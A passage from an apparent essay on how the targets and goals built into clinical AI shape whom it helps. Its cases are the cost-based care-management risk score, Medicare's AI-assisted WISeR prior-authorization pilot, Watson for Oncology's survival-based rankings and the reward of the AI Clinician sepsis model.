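| A | 5 | 2 | $6,200 | 4.60 |
| B | 3 | 10 | $9,000 | 3.20 |
| C | 2 | 7 | $6,200 | 2.15 |

If the programme has one place, B gets it under the cost model and A gets it under the illness model. The cost model also gives A and C the same score, although A has more than twice as many conditions. Both models could predict their targets perfectly and still disagree, because A is ill but rarely sees a doctor, which lowers A's cost score but not A's illness score.

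Obermeyer and colleagues did the same experiment with real records. They trained three models on the same factors, again without race, and gave each a different target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (mainly emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest, using patients the models had not learned from:

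| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Even the highest share is well below the simulation's 46.5%, perhaps partly because the simulation never moved sick white patients from below the cutoff to above it, whereas a retrained model ranks all patients again.

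### Choosing a target means choosing whom to help

Any choice among these targets favours some patients over others. A health system that chooses total cost favours the people it expects to spend the most on. If it chooses avoidable cost, it favours people whose emergencies better care might prevent, and if it chooses chronic conditions, it favours the sickest. A hospital with a fixed budget could defend either cost target, but it should then tell doctors that the score doesn't measure need.

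Counting conditions has problems too. It gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and it can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. An illness target built from medical records could therefore keep some of the bias it was meant to remove. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, which is arguably what matters most. Estimating that would require evidence on how similar patients did with and without the extra help.

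A poor target can make useful-looking factors harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care-management case and argues that more information doesn't always improve a risk score. Developers should leave out a factor if, among otherwise similar patients, it is associated with a higher value of the recorded target but a lower value of the outcome the developers care about. For example, if people who live near a specialist clinic use it more and are slightly healthier as a result, adding distance to the clinic would improve a cost model's predictions but make it worse at finding people in need.

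### Who could have found the fault

A doctor with a complete list of the algorithm's factors would probably have found it reassuring. Diagnoses, drugs and past hospital care all seem relevant to a patient's needs, and race was not among the factors. Knowing each factor's weight might not have helped much either, since heavy use of care often means serious illness. But knowing that the score predicted spending would have given her a reason to doubt a low score for a very ill patient who seldom came to the clinic.

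A doctor still could not have measured the disparity from her own patients. Doctors had some say over who entered the programme, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. This is evidence against relying on a clinician's judgement to catch such faults. A doctor can notice that one patient's score looks too low, but she would need many patients' records to notice that one group's scores are repeatedly too low.

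The hospital had the scores, the medical records and the patients' race, so it could have checked whether patients of different races with the same score were equally ill, without knowing the algorithm's weights. The developer knew that the algorithm predicted cost, but needed health data to see the effects of that target. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a cost target, and that compliance teams may not have known how to test for it. Patients had the least information, because a person whom the algorithm ranked too low might never learn that the programme existed.

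Such a check can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible targets before anyone deploys a model. Its developers tried it on 1,024 patients from the care-management data, about 3% of the total, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. They report that this sample was enough to identify the target that produced the least bias. But the comparison requires data on more than one possible target for the same patients, which a hospital with only billing data can't provide.

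The original study covered one algorithm at one centre, so the gap might have been larger or smaller at other hospitals. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which did not require replacing the factors or making the model readable. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

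The kind of testing London favours would have exposed this fault only if it had measured patients' health instead of their costs and included people the algorithm left out.

### When the company reviewing a request shares the savings

A model with a sensible target can still serve a purpose that its users would question. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. In January 2026 it started a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors there must now either request approval before providing any of 13 services (prior authorization) or accept a review after treatment and before payment. The services include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

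One private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings that result from their work, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, puts their share at up to 20% in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026).

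Suppose a vendor gets 20% of the cost of each $1,000 injection it refuses, or $200, and nothing for each one it approves. The vendor loses the $200 if the patient wins an appeal, but if only one in ten wrongful refusals is overturned, the average wrongful refusal still earns it $180. CMS also pays less to vendors with poor quality scores, which reflect how accurate and prompt their decisions are. EFF found in the first records it obtained that this penalty is only 5–10%. Even with a 10% penalty, the average wrongful refusal would earn the vendor $162.

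This gives a vendor a reason to tolerate wrongful refusals. The vendor bears little of the harm they cause, so in the threshold formula, the threshold that suits its finances may not suit the patient. The incentive doesn't prove that any vendor set its software this way. Vendors can also save money on human review by letting software approve easy cases at once, and CMS can demand corrections or withhold payment from a company that performs badly.

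CMS head Mehmet Oz said WISeR's aim was "not to deny care" but to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors, KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reports. The concern has some basis, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years. CMS also says that WISeR leaves coverage rules unchanged and that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

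### What the approval figures mean

In Texas, where the vendor is Cohere Health, about 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after human review. Nonalgorithmic presents these figures alongside records that EFF published in October 2026, but EFF had already cited the figures in its March complaint, before CMS had released any records. The complaint attributed them to officials quoted by *The Washington Post*.

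Out of every 100 requests, 62 got approval at once, 22 got it after a clinician looked at them, and 16 did not get it. Nonalgorithmic concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI had not approved. The arithmetic is right, since 22 is 58% of 38, but whether "reversed" is accurate depends on what the software did with those 38 requests.

If the software recommended refusing the cases it did not approve, clinicians rejected its advice more often than they followed it. But Cohere told *Medscape Medical News*, in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". By that account, the software approved the clear cases and passed the rest to people without deciding against them. The 62% would then be the share of cases it could settle alone, and the 22 later approvals would not be corrections of its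 mistakes.

Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, similarly says in a press release carried by AM 920 The Answer, *CMS Partners with Humata Health on Initiative to Make Clinical Approvals Faster*, that its software can approve a request immediately but can never deny one. Such software could still disadvantage some patients if it sent their requests to slow human review more often than other people's.

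EFF used the Texas figures to argue that the AI seems to be denying care at disproportionately high rates, noting that private Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 92% of requests. The comparison is weaker than it looks because CMS chose the WISeR services on suspicion of overuse, so even a fair reviewer might refuse more of them. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS Innovation Center, says in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* that he expected some difference from Medicare Advantage, especially early on. Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, expects approvals to increase as doctors learn which documents to send.

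### What the lawsuit brought out

Writing for EFF, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced the October release in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. The release added more than 800 pages, including letters in which CMS challenged four of the six vendors between January and March. The letters are mainly about how the companies handled requests and don't explain the change from 62% to 84% in Texas.

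According to Hanson, CMS found that Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to make an initial decision within three days. CMS also found that Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters, and that Innovaccer's portal in Ohio was still not working after an extended deadline. In Washington state, CMS asked Virtix Health about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

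Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) had pointed out in September that CMS's corrective action against Virtix concerned its operations, not the accuracy of its AI. The regulator's question about denial patterns in the letter goes beyond operations, but it does not establish that the denials were wrong.

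Even the number of refusals is uncertain. EFF reported from the September records that two vendors had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix had denied more than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) draws on the same release but gives 5,944 denials by two vendors. Approval rates can mislead too. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so a high approval rate in Ohio during that period would not have shown how good its AI was.

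The delays seem better documented than wrongful refusals. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Doctors in Ohio described patients waiting in severe pain. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

A better test of the AI would compare its first output on each request with the clinician's decision and with the result of any appeal. It would also need to record what the clinician saw and how long the review took, because a clinician who sees the AI's recommendation may simply agree with it. In a June 2026 letter, House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

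The vendors' financial interest was easier to discover than the factors their software used. CMS announced the share-of-savings arrangement in its public request for applications, although the small size of the quality penalty became public only through the lawsuit. ONC's former label, which required disclosure of who funded a tool, would not necessarily have revealed how the tool's operator profits from refusals. EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data their developers trained them on. A patient in Texas can therefore find out that Cohere may earn money if Medicare doesn't pay for her injection, but she can't find out which facts in her records kept the software from approving it immediately.

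## Watson for Oncology and the patient's own treatment goals

Doctors who used Watson for Oncology, a system that IBM sold to cancer hospitals, had nearly the opposite problem to Medicare patients in the WISeR pilot. The doctors could see most of the facts the system considered and open papers that supported its advice. But the system ranked treatments by a goal that no patient had chosen, and it was easy to overlook that there was a goal.

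IBM turned to cancer after its Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist behind the machine, warned colleagues that his team had built it for trivia questions, not to answer questions in general. A former chief medical scientist at IBM Research recommended starting with narrow tasks, such as predicting who would react badly to a particular drug, but IBM chose treatment recommendations instead.

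### How the system ranked treatments

Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, quote the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall's account of how Watson for Oncology worked. The software first extracted facts from the patient's record, such as age, sex, type and stage of cancer, test results, other illnesses and family history. The doctor checked these facts and added anything relevant that was missing. The software then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). It ordered them by statistics on disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back.

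For each treatment, the doctor could open two lists of papers. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had picked the papers on one list to support the treatment, and the software had found those on the other in a library of more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. The doctor could also look up side effects. Hospitals could add their own guidelines and the drugs available locally.

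The Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists also trained the system. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that a couple of dozen doctors at that one hospital entered their own recommendations, although IBM's advertising stressed how many pages Watson could read in seconds. Software trained this way learns to reproduce those doctors' choices, including the weight they give to survival, side effects and cost. The supporting papers may therefore show only that a treatment was defensible, not why it was rated green, because the doctors may have preferred the treatment first and found papers for it afterwards.

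### What agreement with doctors can prove

Hospitals mostly tested Watson by comparing its advice with their own doctors' choices. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 such studies from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. About half compared Watson with a tumour board, a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Most of the rest compared it with ordinary clinical practice.

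Wu and colleagues report that agreement with Watson ranged from 23.2%, for 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, to 95.83%, for 24 ovarian cancer patients in China. The 23.2% figure comes from a comparison with clinical practice rather than with a tumour board. Their results table also includes a figure below this range, 11.9% for 42 stomach cancer patients in the same Chinese study that found 95.83% for ovarian cancer.

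These percentages depend heavily on what researchers counted as agreement. Most counted a match if the doctors' choice was in the green or amber group, while a few counted only green. In a study of 1,301 Chinese breast cancer patients, agreement was 69.4% by the first standard and 25.1% by the second.

Agreement between Watson and doctors could also change while Watson stayed the same. In South Korea, Watson's recommendations matched doctors' choices for 64.2% of patients with advanced bowel cancer until the national insurer began paying for newer biologic drugs. Doctors switched to those drugs while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy, and agreement fell to 20.3%. In one Chinese study of advanced breast cancer, by contrast, 40.5% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended drugs that Chinese regulators had not yet approved.

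In several studies, Watson and doctors also disagreed more often about older patients. Doctors often give frail people gentler treatment than guidelines recommend, because of their other illnesses and concern for their quality of life. This disagreement may reflect different goals rather than a medical mistake by Watson or the doctors.

IBM promoted Watson's high rate of agreement with doctors. Di Nucci and colleagues accept that this agreement could support using Watson to save doctors time, but it can't show that Watson is better than doctors, because a better system would have to disagree with them sometimes. When Watson and doctors disagree, there is usually no independent way to find out which is right. A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. Watson's answers came from the New York doctors, so an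 agreement study in Seoul or Bangkok partly measured how closely local doctors' habits resembled theirs.

In one stomach cancer study, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. Wu and colleagues advise caution about this difference, because doctors departed from the advice more often when patients had advanced cancer or were frail, and those patients would probably have died sooner anyway.

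Agreement between Watson and doctors also can't reveal a fault they share. If Watson and a tumour board both choose the treatment with the longest survival for a woman who would rather avoid that treatment, the study counts the case as a success.

IBM released Watson for Oncology without publishing any papers to show that it worked as advertised, according to a STAT investigation described in Science-Based Medicine's *IBM Watson versus cancer*. In 2018, several outlets reported on internal IBM documents that described some of the system's advice as "unsafe and incorrect". A Copenhagen hospital tried the system and turned it down, partly because it agreed poorly with the hospital's doctors. Lohr reports that IBM had shelved it by July 2021. In January 2022, the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced a deal to buy data and analytics assets from IBM's Watson Health business.

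### McDougall's objection to a fixed goal

In 2019, McDougall objected that Watson ranked treatments by one value, length of life, and that this value was the same for every patient and in effect hidden. Some people with a terminal illness want more chemotherapy and others want palliative care, so a system that ranks their options identically favors one group's goals over the other's. This criticism would apply even if every recommendation had been medically sound.

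IBM did not conceal that the ranking used survival statistics, but the value judgment behind it was easy to miss because a green label does not prompt anyone to ask what the treatment is best for. McDougall feared that doctors and patients would see the computer as "figuring out the right answer" and forget that the choice involved values.

A drug can improve disease-free survival by delaying a cancer's return without helping patients live longer. So the ranking could also mislead a patient who wanted to live as long as possible, and she would have even less reason to question it.

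McDougall argued that shared decision making requires the ranking of treatments to be based on the patient's values. A doctor can discuss the patient's wishes after Watson displays its list, and Watson did supply information on side effects for that conversation. But the patient then has to argue against a recommendation that she had no part in forming. McDougall instead proposed "value-flexible" systems, which would rank the options by each patient's goals.

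### Two patients with the same prognosis

An invented example shows what such a system would do differently. Two patients have the same cancer and the same outlook. Strong chemotherapy would give either of them an expected 30 months of life, 12 of them with severe side effects. A milder treatment would give 24 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. A simple score for each treatment is

score = months of life − d × months with severe side effects

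where d is the share of a month of life that the patient would give up to avoid a month of severe side effects.

| Whose weights | d | Strong chemotherapy | Milder treatment | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking by survival | 0 | 30.0 | 24.0 | Strong chemotherapy |
| First patient | 0.2 | 27.6 | 23.6 | Strong chemotherapy |
| Second patient | 0.9 | 19.2 | 22.2 | Milder treatment |

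The medical facts are the same in every row. Ranking by survival alone still involves a value judgement, because it sets d to zero and so treats a month of severe vomiting as no worse than any other month. The resulting order happens to be right for the first patient but is wrong for the second.

The two treatments are equally good when d is 0.6, so the doctor needs to know only whether the patient would give up about 18 days of life to avoid a month of severe side effects, not the precise value of d.

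However, the patient's weights are of little use without the right factors. Suppose the first patient also has heart disease, which cuts the expected survival with strong chemotherapy to 25 months. The score for strong chemotherapy falls to 22.6, so the milder treatment, at 23.6, is now better for this patient too. A system that leaves out heart disease will wrongly recommend strong chemotherapy, even though it uses the patient's own weights.

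The formula is also too simple for some goals. Alice, who hoped to live until her granddaughter's birth, would need to know her chance of surviving six months, which she couldn't work out from an average.

### Di Nucci's three objections

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall the same year in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, first objecting that she confuses AI with machine learning. He uses "AI" for machines that mimic human abilities and "machine learning" for systems that do calculations beyond human capacity, and he thinks the wrong label makes Watson sound more threatening than it is. This objection has little bearing on her argument, since a ranking needs a goal whatever people call the software. McDougall (2019) answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

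He also objects that McDougall underestimates how far machine learning could personalise medicine. He agrees that Watson must take patients' values into account, but he thinks such systems are better placed to do this than overworked oncologists. In his view, she should not base a general argument on one version of one company's product. His point about what designers could build is fair, but it is close to what McDougall was asking for, and it does not defend the version that hospitals were using.

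The most important objection, from Di Nucci, concerns what doctors hand over to Watson. He distinguishes giving advice from making decisions, and argues that patients have to take part in the decision but not in producing the evidence-based advice that comes before it. He adds that doctors have always offered patients ranked options, so critics should not worry about ranking only when a computer does it.

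One study that Wu and colleagues reviewed suggests that Watson's advice can easily become the doctor's decision. It compared oncologists' choices in 88 breast cancer cases with Watson's recommendations, before and after the oncologists saw those recommendations. Agreement rose from 62.5% to 87.9% among doctors new to breast cancer and stayed at 80.8% among breast cancer specialists. Wu and colleagues count this as support for less experienced clinicians, and it may well be. But the doctors least able to question Watson's ranking were also among those who moved furthest towards it, and they would have adopted its goal along with its medical knowledge.

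Di Nucci ends by worrying that if Watson included the patient's point of view in its calculations, its advice might become opaque and no longer "purely medical". This worry is in tension with his second objection. In DataEthics' interview *Bioethics Professor*, he said yes when asked whether Watson should therefore leave patients' values out.

In the example above, the months of life and the months of side effects are purely medical, but the ranking of the two treatments also depends on d. The worry about opacity is still a good one. If a system took in a patient's answers and returned only "milder treatment", the doctor could not tell whether the reason was the patient's heart health or wishes. A system could avoid this by showing the medical estimates first and then applying the patient's weights in a separate step that doctor and patient can both check.

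Di Nucci's later chapter with Jensen and Tupasela comes closer to McDougall's view. They point out that one company, IBM, made a contested aim the default by choosing disease-free survival, and they warn against choosing an aim mainly because it is easy to quantify. They also imagine a doctor who answers a patient's question with "It's what Watson recommends". The patient can't challenge an algorithm that isn't in the room the way she could challenge a doctor who gave a personal opinion.

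### Measuring whether choices fit patients' values

Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021), suggest a way to find out whether a ranking has the disputed effects on patients. They first use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy to separate two possible effects. The way Watson presents its results might affect *decisional* autonomy, which concerns how people reach their decisions. The way it produces its knowledge might affect *practical* autonomy, which concerns whether people can act effectively on those decisions.

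They then borrow a measure called *value congruence* from research on patient decision aids, which are materials that explain treatment options and help people work out what matters to them. Value congruence is the extent to which patients' choices match their stated values.

A trial could ask patients how they weigh survival against side effects before they meet the doctor. One group would then see a fixed ranking of treatments, another would see the estimates without a ranking, and a third would see a ranking based on their own weights. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in the fixed-ranking group have weights that favour the milder treatment, but 25 of those 40 choose strong chemotherapy. If the other 75 patients choose in line with their weights, congruence is 75%. If congruence were 95% among patients who saw only the estimates, McDougall would have good evidence for her concern. If it were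 the same in all three groups, Di Nucci could reasonably say that doctors and patients were treating the ranking as advice.

This would be a more relevant test of Watson than agreement with a tumour board, but many people have no settled view on such trade-offs before they fall ill, and their answers may depend on how the question is worded. A patient may also change her mind for good reasons during the consultation, which a simple comparison would count as a failure. And a choice can match a patient's values but rest on a wrong survival estimate.

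### Funer's graded requirement

McDougall and Di Nucci argue about systems that recommend treatment. Funer asks more broadly how much insight each kind of medical decision requires, and answers that it is a matter of degree.

He starts from what he calls an "epistemic gap" between statistics, which describe groups, and the individual patient, who may be an exception. Doctors deal with the gap by judging which evidence applies to this patient and fitting it into what they already know about her. They can't do this with a recommendation whose origin they can't inspect, and they can't explain it to the patient in a way that lets her judge it.

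A second problem is that using a system with a fixed goal risks imposing that goal on patients who don't share it. If everyone wanted the same thing from treatment, a sufficiently good system could calculate what was best for each person. Funer doubts that anyone could write down such a universal goal in a form that a machine could use. Longer life isn't one, since most people care about other things as well.

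From this he concludes that users need more insight into the factors a system considered and the goals it pursued the more a decision turns on values. He looks at how far the decision reaches into the patient's life, what risks and benefits it carries, what the alternatives are, and whether anyone can reverse it. His examples fall roughly into two groups:

| Proven accuracy may be enough | Users need insight into factors and goals |
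|---|---|
| Detecting skin cancer in images | Starting long treatment that severely restricts a person's life |
| Reading radiology scans | Judging whether a patient is capable of consenting |
| Choosing the surgical route once patient and doctor have decided to operate | Deciding whether to continue life support |

Even for the decisions on the left, he expects developers to meet quality standards and remove unwanted biases, and doctors to consider what the system could not. He also allows that some patients want the fullest possible understanding, while others are content with a doctor they can question and who is accountable for the decision.

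Funer contrasts this with the stricter position of Scott Robbins, who would keep machine learning out of any decision that requires an explanation. Funer would permit opaque recommendations in an emergency or when there is no alternative. He is less sure what should happen when an opaque system contradicts a doctor who has rechecked her own reasoning. The disagreement may expose her mistake, but if it doesn't, he sees a stalemate.

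In reply to London's comparison with aspirin and lithium, he argues that taking such a drug once has limited consequences, which doctors can largely make up for afterwards. This argument works for aspirin but works badly for lithium, which people often take for years and which can damage the kidneys. London's other critics gave a better answer, which is that a doctor knows why she is prescribing lithium. If that is right, important decisions require a clear account of aims and consequences more than a view of the mechanism.

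### Testing where the line falls

Image reading seems to belong on the left of the table until the software turns a probability into a recommendation. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a commentary on this step by Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and colleagues. Programmers often set the threshold for recommending follow-up, and the doctor doesn't see the threshold or the probability of cancer, so she can't tell whether a patient who dreads a missed cancer is just below the threshold.

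Birch and colleagues want the patient's values to set the threshold. Before the scan, patients would fill in a short questionnaire about missed disease, unnecessary procedures and quality of life. Software could use the answers to adjust its threshold, or it could give the doctor the probability and let her apply what she knows of the patient's wishes. According to Stanford HAI, the group favours giving the doctor the probability, and patients they consulted did not want the doctor left out.

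The idea is sound, but converting patients' answers into a threshold is hard. Stanford HAI suggests a threshold of perhaps 90% for a patient who is averse to treatment. Under the threshold formula, 90% is right only for a patient who considers a needless procedure nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Very few people who say they would like to stay out of hospital believe that. The figure is only an illustration, but a real questionnaire could also produce too high a threshold and lead patients to forgo tests they would have wanted. Some people will have no clear preference, so someone must still choose a default.

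Funer's distinction therefore applies within a single product. When a scan reader reports a well-tested probability, doctor and patient can make the value judgement themselves, even if nobody can follow how it reached the number. They lose that choice if the same network applies a hidden threshold, because the value judgement is already built into the threshold.

The choice of operation can also depend on the patient's goals, even when it looks like a technical matter. In thyroid cancer, Watson often recommended removing the whole gland where tumour boards chose to remove half. Without a thyroid, a patient needs hormone tablets for life, while leaving half of it may mean more worry about the cancer returning. Even when everyone agrees on surgery, patients can reasonably differ on which of these they would rather live with.

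A model's accuracy may not be enough for decisions about life support, even when people supply the values, as they did with the scan reader. Suppose an opaque model estimates that an unconscious patient has a 5% chance of recovering, and the doctors and family then decide based on what the patient would have wanted. Suppose also that hospitals in the training data usually withdrew life support from patients with a certain brain scan result. Those patients died, and the model learned to associate the result with death. Like the asthma rule in the pneumonia records, the estimate would be accurate for patients whose doctors continued the same practice, but it could be badly wrong for someone whose doctors kept treating. The family needs someone to have examined the model's factors because the data reflect past decisions to withdraw treatment, not because anyone disagrees about values. Funer's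 criterion of reversibility covers this case better than his appeal to values, because nobody can correct a mistaken withdrawal of life support after the patient has died.

His exception for emergencies also needs some care. A decision to resuscitate involves values as much as one made over several weeks, but there is less time to make it. The hospital can still examine the system's goal in advance and decide which patients the advice should not apply to.

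Another difficulty with grading the requirement by how much a decision depends on values is that a doctor may not know this until she has learned the system's goal and asked whether the patient shares it. So it makes sense to grade the requirement for insight into factors, which can be difficult or impossible to get, but to state the goal every time. For Watson, the line "ranked by expected time without cancer" above the list of treatments would have been enough.

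### Building patients' values into newer systems

Progress on value-flexible systems has been slow, at least in cancer surgery. Wu and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2025 and found 59, which covered Watson, language models, guideline-based tools and others. They conclude that systems still have limited ability to capture patients' values, life priorities and treatment goals, although patients' preferences often override the systems' advice. The guideline-based tools agreed with tumour boards in up to 99% of cases, so a system can evidently reach high agreement without taking account of what the patient wants.

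Some designers would rather have software help doctors think about values than have it calculate with them. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* proposes "value-aware" software for intensive care that would help doctors weigh trade-offs through conversation. Because the purpose of decision support is to influence decisions, the paper drops the idea that it should avoid influencing doctors and focuses on whether the influence serves the doctor's and the patient's goals.

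*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a 2026 proposal by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues to attach a label called Values In the Model to clinical AI. The label would make a system's values visible without changing them. Testers would give each system a large set of invented cases in which values conflict, then compare its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. The label might show that a system tends to recommend aggressive treatment, or that its answers match those of most insurers more often than those of most patients. Developers would also have to disclose whether they had deliberately tuned the system, for instance to recommend more procedures.

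One of their examples is a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physiotherapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the man can't detect the financial motive from the advice alone. ONC's former label called for a tool's developer, funding and intended use, which might have given a hint. The new label would report how the tool behaves when financial interests and patient care conflict.

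Clinicians in the comparison groups don't always agree with each other, though. When clinicians were asked whether to force a feeding tube on a young woman hospitalised with anorexia, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. The label "agrees with clinicians" would mean very little for such a case, so a system's label would have to include the split. Developers may also end up training new models on the test cases, so testers would have to keep replacing the cases.

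Such a label describes a system's general tendency, which is probably most useful to a hospital deciding what to buy. The second patient in the chemotherapy example could learn from it that the system favours survival over comfort. That would be a good reason to distrust the order of the list, but the patient would still need to know the expected months of life and of side effects for each treatment to work out the right order.

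## A sepsis treatment model with its goal written as a reward

A doctor could easily overlook that Watson ranked treatments by survival. The goal of a model that learns by trial and feedback is harder to miss, at least for anyone who reads the code, because developers must write a reward before training can begin. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known model of this kind. Unlike Epic's alert, which predicts sepsis, the AI Clinician recommends treatment for intensive-care patients who already have it.

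Every four hours, the model suggests a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Both help keep blood flowing to the organs, but too much fluid can do harm, and doctors vary widely in how much of each they give.

### How the AI Clinician learned doses

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model to choose a series of actions. A chess program can do this by playing games and seeing which moves lead to wins. Nobody can let a program experiment on seriously ill people, so the AI Clinician learned from the records of 13,666 admissions to intensive care at one Boston hospital. Its developers had to define four things:

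- The *state* is the patient's condition during a four-hour period. The software used 48 facts, such as age, blood pressure and blood tests, to sort these periods into 750 groups of similar cases.
- The *action* is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five dose levels for each.
- The *reward* is +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. It comes at the end of the record, and nothing before then earns any points.
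- The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state.

The software counted how often each action in each state had led to each other state. From these counts it could calculate the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, and P is the probability of reaching it. R is the reward for arriving there, and "max Q" is the value of the best action in that state. The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The computer started with a random policy, calculated the values under it, switched to the best action in each state, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing.

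Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient can get treatment A or treatment B. A gives her a 60% chance of moving to a state worth 80 points and a 40% chance of moving to one worth 0, so its value is 0.99 × 48, or 47.5. B gives her a 70% chance of the first state and a 30% chance of the second, so its value is 55.4, and the policy recommends B. Ignoring the discount, a state worth 80 points means a 90% chance of survival and a state worth 0 means a 50% chance. The model has in effect estimated that 74% of such patients would survive with A and 78% with B.

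On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In records from other hospitals, doctors had given a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy would have recommended one 30% of the time.

### What the reward counts and what it leaves out

A clinician who reads the reward learns what the AI Clinician's advice is for, which can help her interpret a surprising recommendation. If it suggests a vasopressor for a patient with normal blood pressure, the advice isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model's goal is 90-day survival, not a particular blood pressure.

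She also learns that the model receives the same 100 points whether a surviving patient recovers fully or can no longer live independently. It loses no points when a patient suffers discomfort or receives treatment they had asked not to have. McDougall criticised much the same fixed aim in Watson.

The developers removed patients from the data if doctors appeared to have withdrawn their treatment, because decisions about them no longer aimed at survival and would have distorted what the model learned. This was sensible, but it left the model with little data on cases in which survival had stopped being the goal. A doctor should therefore be cautious about using its advice for a patient who might not want every possible treatment.

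The numbers +100 and −100 themselves carry little information. With only one outcome to reward, +1 and −1 would have produced the same policy. The size of a reward starts to matter when developers add a second item. Suppose treatment A restores normal blood pressure by the next step in 90% of patients and B does so in 50%. Suppose also that 4 patients in 100 survive A with a severe disability, and 14 in 100 survive B with one. Without the discount, the values are:

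| Reward | A | B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 for survival, −100 for death | 48 | 56 | B |
| As above, plus 25 for normal blood pressure at the next step | 70.5 | 68.5 | A |
| +100 for survival without severe disability, 0 for survival with it, −100 for death | 44 | 42 | A |

Any bonus above 20 points for blood pressure would change the advice from B to A, although fewer patients would survive.

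Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the AI Clinician for having no such intermediate rewards. Doctors use fluids and vasopressors to correct low blood pressure over minutes or hours, and a model rewarded only for survival may never learn the connection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that survival is what matters to patients. Trials comparing blood-pressure targets had found no difference in deaths, and some treatments that improved short-term signs had made long-term survival worse. They added that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

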